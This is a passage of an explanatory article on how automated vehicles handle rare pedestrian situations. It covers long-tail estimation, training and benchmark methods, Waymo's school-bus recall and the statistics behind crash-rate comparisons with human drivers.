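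Better measurements can still improve decisions indirectly by reducing false alarms. If an extra sensor cuts false alarms to a tenth, developers can remove a delay like Uber's, or accept a lower confidence score, without causing more unnecessary stops than before. Pedestrians benefit only if developers use the improvement this way, but developers could instead keep the old thresholds and sell a smoother ride.

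## Do more data and larger models solve the problem?

Even with perfect measurements, a car's software would have to label unfamiliar shapes and predict what people will do. It learns to do both from examples, so developers usually respond to its mistakes with more data and larger models. These generally improve average performance, but they may not help with a kind of pedestrian that no car in the fleet has encountered.

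### Why rare cases keep appearing

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together are not. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of how much of the tail a fleet has yet to meet:

chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ N₁ ÷ N

where N is the number of encounters so far and N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a fleet has recorded a million encounters with pedestrians, and 500 types have appeared once each, such as a man carrying a canoe on his head. Then about 1 in 2,000 further encounters will be of a new type.

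If we set aside one of the million encounters at random, its type is missing from the rest only if it was the sole example, which is true of 500 of the million. The next encounter on the same streets has nearly the same chance, about 500 in a million, of being a type missing from the data.

More data lowers this rate, but often slowly. In some long-tailed distributions, the number of types seen exactly once grows with the square root of the number of encounters. If 5,000 types had appeared once after 100 million encounters, for example, about 1 in 20,000 further encounters would be of a new type. New types would be only ten times rarer than they were after one million encounters, despite a hundred times as much data. If the fleet had meanwhile grown from one million encounters a week to 20 million, it would meet new types about 1,000 times a week instead of 500.

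The estimate depends on how finely someone divides encounters into types, and a new type does not always cause a failure. A detector that recognizes a pedestrian in a green dinosaur costume will probably recognize one in a purple dinosaur costume. The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same, so its estimate is likely to be too low when a company moves into a new city.

Training also gives rare types little weight, because it usually reduces the average error, which depends mostly on ordinary encounters. A larger model can therefore have a lower average error without being any better at a particular rare type.

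### Searching driving logs

Companies record far more driving than people can watch, so their recordings may already contain useful examples that nobody has found. *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) describes a tool that searches recordings for rare scenes.

The tool starts with a detector that looks for objects named in a text list, such as debris or construction workers. It keeps every detection that scores above 0.15, a deliberately low threshold. Three vision-language models then each receive the detections and images from three forward-facing cameras. They check doubtful detections against the images, describe the scene and rate its risk from 0 to 10. A language model combines their outputs, and a final step penalises any object that neither the detector nor the other models identified.

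Guillen-Perez ran the tool on 2,550 moments from nuScenes and checked its results by hand on 108 difficult ones. In the table, recall is the share of relevant features that a search found, and precision is the share of its results that were right. CLIP is an older model that scores how well an image matches a text description.

| Search method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords for each recording | 60% | 41% |
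| CLIP | 48% | 68% |
| One vision-language model, Qwen3-VL | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL with the detector's list | 93% | 71% |
| Full tool | 97% | 71% |

The tool clearly beat the older methods, but the exact figures are doubtful. In a breakdown by five categories, only one has recall above 96.6 per cent and only one other has precision below 71.2 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the totals. Recall was 89 per cent for hazards involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

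Precision would also be much lower on ordinary driving. If the tool wrongly flagged 2 per cent of ordinary images and a rare scene appeared in 0.03 per cent, it would flag about 290 real examples and 20,000 false ones in a million images. Checking 20,000 images is still much easier than checking a million. But the tool takes about a minute per image on one graphics card, so searching an hour of driving sampled at one image per second would take 60 hours.

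The tool also misclassified a wheelchair user in a traffic lane. A vision-language model correctly described the person as using a wheelchair, but the output format had no category for wheelchair users, so the tool filed them under "cyclist in lane". An engineer who searched the results for wheelchairs would have missed this scene. And because the tool examines single moments, it can't directly detect someone turning back halfway across the road.

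Searching logs helps developers learn more from the man with the canoe and perhaps find other people carrying boats, but it can't find a type of pedestrian that no car has recorded. Guillen-Perez also did not train a driving system on the scenes the tool found, so the study measures only the search, not any improvement in driving.

### Training on the hardest cases

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, tested how extra training on difficult scenes affects a model. They studied delivery robots and other machines that travel among pedestrians, not road cars, but the same training problem arises in both.

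One model was trained on about 500 hours of video that people filmed while walking through 30 cities. Given recent images and a nearby destination, the model plans a route for the next five seconds. Its error is the distance between that route and the one the walker took.

The researchers called an episode rare if its combination of objects, positions and movement was among the most unusual 5 per cent. They called it hard if the model's error was among the worst 3 per cent, either on average or at the end of the route. Only 24 per cent of the hard episodes were rare, and 14 per cent of the rare ones were hard. (These two figures imply that about 8 per cent of episodes were rare, not 5, so at least one of them may be wrong.)

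Most of the model's worst errors therefore occurred in situations that were not especially unusual by this measure. Collecting more rare scenes would not obviously fix those errors.

Xia and colleagues then trained the model further on random episodes, hard episodes or both, and tested it on episodes kept out of training.

| Extra training | Average error, all test episodes | Average error, hard test episodes |
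|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 cm | 28.6 cm |
| Random episodes | 9.1 cm | 27.7 cm |
| Hard episodes | 12.1 cm | 23.0 cm |
| Hard and random episodes | 9.3 cm | 21.7 cm |

Training only on hard episodes reduced the error on hard test episodes by 20 per cent but raised the overall error by 29 per cent. A network can lose some of what it has learned when later training covers a different mix of cases. Adding random episodes to the training data prevented most of this loss and also gave the best result on the hard episodes.

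Some of the improvement on hard test episodes could be chance. The researchers selected these episodes because the original model made large errors on them, so almost any retrained model would do a little better. But random training reduced the error by only 3 per cent, so chance probably explains little of the 24 per cent reduction from the mixture.

The model improved on hard episodes it had not seen, but these came from the same video collection as its training episodes. The result is good evidence that targeted training helps with new examples of known difficulties, but much weaker evidence that it helps with new kinds of difficulty.

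### Staged and simulated encounters

Developers can also stage encounters that their cars have not recorded. On a closed track, they can choose what a mannequin wears and when it crosses, and the car's real sensors record the result. Google's session with children in Halloween costumes served a similar purpose. But each staged encounter takes time, so developers can run only a small sample of the possible combinations. A car that handles a staged case well may also do worse after a small change, such as the reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's experiment.

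Simulation makes it easy to produce many versions of a scenario. A developer who simulates a child running out from behind a van can vary the child's speed and starting time, the width of the gap and the car's speed. With 20 values for each, there are 160,000 versions. These can show where the planner begins to fail, but in every one a child runs out from behind a van. A child crawling after a ball will not appear unless someone thinks to simulate that case.

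A simulation's usefulness also depends on what it supplies to the software. Some simulators give the planner a ready-made list of road users and their positions. These can improve braking and route choice, but they can't train the detector to recognise a wheelchair because they bypass it. Others produce artificial camera images and lidar points, which exercise the whole system but need realistic cloth, lighting and reflections.

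Generative video models can produce such images without developers having to build every scene by hand. A developer can type a description, or alter a real recording so that an ordinary pedestrian wears a large costume. The model can also produce scenes that nobody requested, which in principle makes it more useful for unforeseen cases. But a model trained on videos with few wheelchair users may draw the chairs badly or make them move in impossible ways, and a detector trained on the results could learn those mistakes.

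Xia and colleagues' robot experiments show how much a change in the source of data can matter. When they trained a version of their model on walking videos and tested it on recordings from real robots, its average error rose from 9.4 to 95.3 centimetres. The robots' cameras had different viewpoints, and the robots moved differently from people. Further training on robot recordings reduced the error to 20.6 centimetres. These experiments didn't use simulation, but artificial images also differ from real ones, so developers need to test on real recordings before they rely on improvements seen in simulation.

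A fair test of generated scenes would keep all real examples of one type of pedestrian, such as people carrying mattresses, out of training. Developers would train one detector with generated examples of that type and another without, then compare the two on the real examples they held back. If the first detector did better, that would show that generated examples can replace missing real ones for a type the developers thought of. To test whether the benefit extends to other types, they would also need a type that appeared in neither the real nor the generated training data.

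### Large driving models

Vision-language models are the most promising remedy for unseen cases, because their training covers much more than driving. A model trained on web pictures of parades, circuses and fancy-dress parties may recognise a person in a dinosaur costume without any examples from driving footage. Some developers use such models only to search or label recordings, while others train them to plan the car's path, as Waymo did with its research model EMMA.

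In *Semantic-Drive*, the model correctly described a wheelchair without special training on wheelchair users, which is a small example of this broader knowledge. In another scene, the tool correctly identified a dumpster blocking the car's lane but initially gave it a risk score of only 3 out of 10. A car with the same weakness could recognise an obstacle and still not slow down enough.

Xia and colleagues provide some evidence that written reasoning helps with unfamiliar data. One version of their model describes the scene and explains its plan in writing before choosing a route, while another plans directly. On the walking videos, the reasoning version's average error was 9 per cent lower. On the robot recordings, before any training on robot data, its error was 35 per cent lower but still 61.9 centimetres, about seven times as high as on the videos.

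Reasoning also takes time. In *Semantic-Drive*, Qwen3-VL needed 31.5 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. A car at 25 mph would travel about 350 metres in that time. *Semantic-Drive* works on stored recordings, and a driving model would run on faster hardware with a shorter output, but even an extra half second can determine whether the car stops in time. A large model may be more useful for training a smaller, faster one, or for choosing a cautious speed well before an emergency.

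Size alone is also a poor guide to performance. Qwen3-VL, with 30 billion parameters in total, found 93 per cent of the relevant features in the search test, while Gemma 3, with 27 billion, found 73 per cent. The two models differ in training, design and use of computing time. In Takken and You's night-time test, neither of two leading general-purpose models predicted crossings as well as people did.

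### What long-tail benchmarks measure

Ordinary driving benchmarks contain few rare scenes, so researchers at Waymo built a benchmark from scenes chosen for their difficulty. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes 4,021 recordings, totalling about 12 hours, of situations that each occur less than 0.03 per cent of the time. If that figure refers to driving time, recording 12 hours of any one such situation by random sampling would take at least 40,000 hours of driving.

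*WOD-E2E* tests how well an end-to-end model plans a path from camera images. Many older benchmarks score a plan by its distance from the path the recorded car took, which penalises safe alternatives. If the recorded driver passed a fallen cyclist on the left, a plan to stop would count as an error. *WOD-E2E* instead scores plans using human raters' preferences among possible paths, so more than one response can score well.

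This is a better measure for unusual situations, but the model never drives the car. The recorded pedestrian does not react to the model's plan, and an early mistake does not put the car in a worse position a second later. A high score is therefore only partial evidence that a model could handle the same scene on the road.

Even a few thousand scenes can leave much uncertainty about how often a system fails on any one type. By a common rule of thumb, a system that handles n independent examples without a failure has a true failure rate below about 3 ÷ n, with 95 per cent confidence. A model that handled all 40 scenes with wheelchair users could still fail in up to about 7 per cent of such encounters.

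Waymo withheld the raters' labels for the test scenes, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the answers. But a model can still train on other scenes from the same collection, so the hidden test mainly measures how well it handles new examples of similar situations. Researchers could test how a model handles unseen types by removing a whole category from training, as Yan and colleagues did with chairs and ladders in *DriveOSS*.

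### A known case that survived a software fix

Stopped school buses are a well-known hazard, and Waymo's cars meet them often. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that its cars safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Yet the cars repeatedly passed buses with their lights flashing.

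NHTSA opened its first evaluation in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta. The agency considered earlier incidents likely, partly because Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. A failure too rare to appear in a small trial can happen many times at that scale.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of one fault. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Afterward, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. The change to prediction caused a failure in a situation the engineers already knew about.

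Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. In early December, the company said it believed its software updates would fix the problem, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

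The fault probably did not explain every violation. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. Violations also continued after the fix. On 19 December, a Waymo car in Austin appeared to slow without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

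One of these had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past the bus.

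The car had been the first vehicle to stop, and its software had asked a human assistant for help instead of guessing. But the assistant gave the wrong answer, and better training for the prediction network would not have corrected it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A model trained to imitate the drivers on that street would have had several examples of the wrong behaviour, so adding more human driving data without checking it could make this problem worse.

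Waymo told The Independent that it had collected data with the district on various light patterns and conditions, and that its performance had improved materially since the update. Such data can help if the system has trouble recognising some buses' signals, but is less useful if the system recognises the signals and still moves off too soon.

A rough calculation shows why engineers can struggle to confirm that a fix has worked. If "thousands" of encounters means 2,000 a week, Waymo's cars had about 40,000 in the first five months of the school year. The 33 known violations in Austin and Atlanta would then be about one per 1,200 encounters, though the true rate could be higher because other places may have missed some violations. By the earlier rule of thumb, engineers would need about 3,600 varied encounters without a failure to be confident that a new version did better than this. Simulation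 can produce that many encounters, but they will vary only in the ways that someone has included.

NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into the fix covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency will also try to identify what caused the incidents after the fix. Most of the incidents in NHTSA's count happened after the fix, so if the count includes the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the original fault, it must also include at least 13 later incidents.

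Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March 2026 is fairly strong evidence of improvement. Austin alone had been recording about five violations a month, and schools have been open for roughly five months since then. However, some violations may have gone uncited, and the lack of citations doesn't show whether better software, better remote assistance or fewer trips near buses caused the improvement.

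While engineers look for a cause, a company can keep its cars out of the situation. Koopman reports in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but the district's police chief said the company declined. Waymo did restrict its service after two other faults in 2026. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits before it had a full remedy for software that could drive into standing water on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones. Such limits reduce service, but they can prevent failures whose causes engineers don't yet understand, provided someone has recognised the situation as dangerous.

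## How do automated vehicles compare with human drivers around pedestrians?

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses, but they rarely injure pedestrians. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, according to Waymo's published safety data. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, which would make Waymo's total 93 per cent lower.

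### Waymo's pedestrian figures

The cars drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash with an alleged injury, regardless of severity or fault, so the nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica should be among the seven.

Dividing crashes by miles gives the rates:

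Waymo: 7 ÷ 271.3 = 0.026 per million miles

Human drivers: 93 ÷ 271.3 = 0.34 per million miles

That is one crash every 39 million miles for Waymo and one every 2.9 million for human drivers. With only seven Waymo crashes, chance could have made the count somewhat higher or lower. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.8 to 14.4 crashes. If the benchmark of 93 is right, Waymo's true rate is between 84 and 97 per cent lower than the human one.

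The newest peer-reviewed figures cover fewer miles, 56.7 million up to January 2025. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian injury crashes, which Human Progress puts at 92 per cent. The reduction has barely changed as the mileage has grown. An earlier edition of Waymo's data also gave 92 per cent, with 62 fewer crashes than expected, which implies that about five had occurred.

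### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo bases its benchmark for human drivers on police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where pedestrians are rare and its cars had driven little until recently. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have since developed human benchmarks for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*.

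It then adjusts for place, because robotaxis spend more time than most cars in dense districts with many pedestrians. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe the method, which weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area × human crash rate in area)

Suppose human drivers have 0.8 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 0.1 elsewhere. If they drive 20 per cent of their miles in the centre, their average is 0.24. If robotaxis drive 60 per cent of theirs there, weighting the human rates to match gives a benchmark of 0.52. The adjustment is fair, but it assumes that robotaxis and human drivers use similar streets within each area. A robotaxi that avoids the hardest junctions would have an easier task than its benchmark implies.

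Waymo also corrects for human crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. That estimate covers all injury crashes nationwide, and the unreported share for pedestrian crashes in these cities may differ. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 63 crashes and Waymo's rate would still be 89 per cent lower.

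The benchmark does not account for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage, while a smaller share would mean the comparison overstates it.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. This matches police data, which omits vehicles that were not hit. But if a Waymo car blocked a crosswalk and a pedestrian walking round it was hit by another car, the crash would not count against Waymo.

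The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a careful person. Waymo's model of an attentive driver allows that comparison for individual crashes, but not for the whole fleet. Some human-driven cars also lack automatic emergency braking (AEB). If no human-driven cars had AEB now and it cut their pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent, fitting it to all of them would lower the benchmark to about 68, and Waymo's rate would still be 90 per cent lower.

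### An independent count

IIHS has published the most useful outside check, a July 2026 preprint titled *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They then compared the incidents they judged reportable with human drivers' police-reported crashes. This avoids estimating how many human crashes went unreported, but it depends on the researchers' judgement and on mileage data from Waymo.

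Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds per mile than human drivers. The evidence on pedestrian crashes was much weaker because there were so few. The cars had one in 50 million miles, while human drivers would have had about four over the same distance.

| Source | Period | Miles (millions) | Pedestrian crashes | Expected at human rate | Difference from human rate (95% interval) |
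|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | To June 2026 | 271.3 | 7 | 93 | 93% lower (84% to 97% lower) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 2021–2024 | 50.0 | 1 | 4.2 | 76% lower (97% lower to 69% higher) |

The interval in the second row includes zero difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers. If the cars had been just as likely to hit pedestrians, they would have had one crash or none about 8 per cent of the time.

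Kusano and colleagues found a significant reduction over nearly the same miles, probably mainly because they used a different human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues' human rate is 0.08 pedestrian crashes per million miles, a quarter of Waymo's current benchmark. Under-reporting explains only part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues also used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figure includes Oakland and other surrounding places, but Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city.

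Waymo's adjustment for location seems justified, so the lower human rate probably understates the risk on the streets its cars use. Even at that rate, human drivers would have had about 23 crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven is 69 per cent fewer, with an interval of roughly 37 to 88 per cent. This calculation is rough because it combines two definitions of a crash and slightly different sets of cities. It still suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers around pedestrians, though how much safer depends heavily on the benchmark.

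Some safety comparisons make automated vehicles look better than they should, because many of these vehicles carry few or no people who could be injured. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty. The lack of occupants hardly affects the pedestrian figures, because the person at risk is outside the car.

### What zero crashes can show

If crashes happen independently at a steady rate r, the chance of having none in N miles is

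e^(−rN)

If the true crash rate is r per mile, the chance of driving N miles without a crash falls to 5 per cent when rN is about 3. The rule of thumb for test scenes therefore also works for miles. After N miles without a crash, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is about 3 ÷ N crashes per mile.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a fatal crash rate well above the human one. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 3 ÷ 50, or 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 0.022 in the same study.

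Pedestrian deaths are rarer still. American drivers killed 6,272 pedestrians in 2019 and drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which is roughly one pedestrian death every 500 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it did better than this, a fleet would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without killing a pedestrian. That is more than five times Waymo's total, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes.

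The same rule limits what we can learn about particular groups. Suppose wheelchair users are involved in 1 per cent of human drivers' pedestrian injury crashes. The benchmark of 93 crashes would then include about one involving a wheelchair user. If Waymo's cars were twice as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, there would still be a 16 per cent chance that the cars had injured none so far. To rule out a rate higher than the human one, the cars would need to drive nearly 900 million miles without injuring a wheelchair user.

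### Other operators and missing information

Waymo is the only American operator that has published enough mileage data for this kind of comparison. Other companies publish little or none, according to Teoh and colleagues, and no national rule requires them to. Federal crash reports show that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 incidents in the study period, ten of them possibly serious enough to report to the police. Without knowing how many miles Zoox drove, we can't tell whether that is a high or low rate.

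Cruise had two possibly reportable pedestrian crashes while operating without a driver, and Waymo had one. The study had no matching mileage for Cruise, so these counts don't show whether its record was worse. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that the companies reported to California regulators, which included only about three-quarters of a million driverless miles for Cruise. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have caused fewer than one pedestrian injury over that distance.

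Teoh and colleagues' data ends before Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025. Tesla's figures for supervised driving can't replace robotaxi data because they include the driver's interventions. The federal reports cover only the United States, so they exclude the robotaxis that companies such as Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate in China. To compare a Chinese fleet fairly with human drivers, researchers would need its driverless mileage, its pedestrian injuries and a human crash rate for the same streets.

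In the American crash reports, nearly all the written accounts that Teoh and colleagues read had some information redacted, and a few were blacked out completely. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact. Since then, a damage threshold has excluded many minor incidents, so a fall in the total number of reports after that date would not show that the cars had become safer.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found further problems when using a language model to classify the reports. Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator in its driverless cars, while Cruise entered "remote". A search for "none" among the 2021–2024 reports returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, so a researcher who used it to find all driverless cars would study Waymo almost exclusively.

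The companies also write the accounts themselves. Of 241 incidents with a recorded injury, 18 had accounts that did not mention the injury, and the model classified those incidents as too minor to report to the police. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the written account. A company's description can affect who appears to have hit whom, even when the other fields in the report are accurate.

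Companies can also leave out important facts. In 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise, which had failed to fully report a San Francisco crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

### Night, mid-block crossings, children and wheelchair users

Waymo's study and the one by Teoh and colleagues both put all pedestrians into one category, as many training datasets do. Neither gives separate pedestrian crash rates for darkness, mid-block crossings, children or wheelchair users.

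The closest result concerns darkness, but it covers all crashes, not just those involving pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. This does not mean that the cars are worse than people at night, because they may do more of their driving then, and they may also avoid so many crashes during the day that those at night make up a larger share.

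If Waymo vehicles and human drivers drove the same share of their miles in the dark, Waymo's crash rate would be about half the human rate in the dark and a quarter of it in daylight. A smaller advantage at night would be plausible because cameras work less well in the dark. But nobody has published the mileage needed to check this, and only one of the 64 Waymo crashes in the sample involved a pedestrian.

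We can't calculate a useful rate from the two contacts with children recorded by January 2026 without knowing how many children Waymo's cars had passed and how many of those had run into the road. Human drivers don't record such encounters, so a comparison would also need data from roadside cameras or human-driven cars fitted with sensors.

Waymo could publish data for its own side of the comparison, because its cars already detect and track the people around them. It could report how often the cars meet someone crossing mid-block and how often they have to brake hard. It also publishes the identifiers of its federal crash reports, so outside researchers can look up all seven pedestrian injury crashes. Researchers could learn a good deal about each crash, but seven are too few to calculate reliable rates by age, lighting and type of crossing.

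### The 2024 matched study

Critics of automated driving sometimes cite a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding. As Jang summarises it, the study compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles did better in most scenarios, but their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as frequent when turning.

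These figures are odds ratios calculated from crashes, so they do not show that an automated car is 5.25 times as likely to crash per mile driven at dusk. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difference.

| | Daylight | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven by each group | 100 million | 10 million |
| Human drivers' crashes | 200 | 30 |
| Automated cars' crashes | 20 | 12 |

The odds that an automated car's crash happened at dusk are 12 to 20, and for a human driver's crash they are 30 to 200. The odds ratio is

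(12 ÷ 20) ÷ (30 ÷ 200) = 4

Yet at dusk the automated cars had 60 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers. The ratio is high because they did even better in daylight. It would have been higher still if they had also driven more miles at dusk.

Abdel-Aty and Ding matched crashes that happened in similar conditions, which makes their calculation more careful than this one, but it still lacks mileage. Their result gives reasonable grounds to investigate low light and turns. It doesn't measure how dangerous robotaxis are to pedestrians, because it covers all crashes and includes cars with a human supervising. It is also out of date, since more than four-fifths of Waymo's driverless miles have come after 2024.

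Jang also compared the types of crash without using mileage, but looked only at driverless operation. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Jang does not treat this result as directly comparable with the earlier, seemingly contradictory result on turning, because the studies grouped turns differently and used different vehicles.

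### How a low injury rate can hide a weakness

An overall rate depends mostly on the situations that injure the most people. Suppose that 90 of the 93 expected crashes involve ordinary pedestrians and three involve people whom the software often fails to recognise. A fleet that prevents 95 per cent of the ordinary crashes but has twice as many of the others would have

90 × 0.05 + 3 × 2 = 10.5 crashes

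This is 89 per cent below the human figure, but the fleet is twice as dangerous as human drivers to the second group. People in that group would be right to object, even though pedestrians as a whole would be much safer.

Some failures don't appear in injury rates. Illegally passing a school bus usually harms nobody, because a child is seldom stepping out at that moment. Counting violations reveals the risk long before enough children are hurt to change the injury rate.

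A fault can also appear suddenly, because a software update reaches the whole fleet within days. If a fleet driving two million miles a week injured pedestrians at twice the human rate for two weeks after a bad release, there would be about three extra crashes. Waymo's total would rise from seven to ten, still 89 per cent below the benchmark. Comparing each release with the one before would make such a fault easier to notice, but injuries are so rare that engineers would have to compare hard braking, near misses and traffic violations instead.
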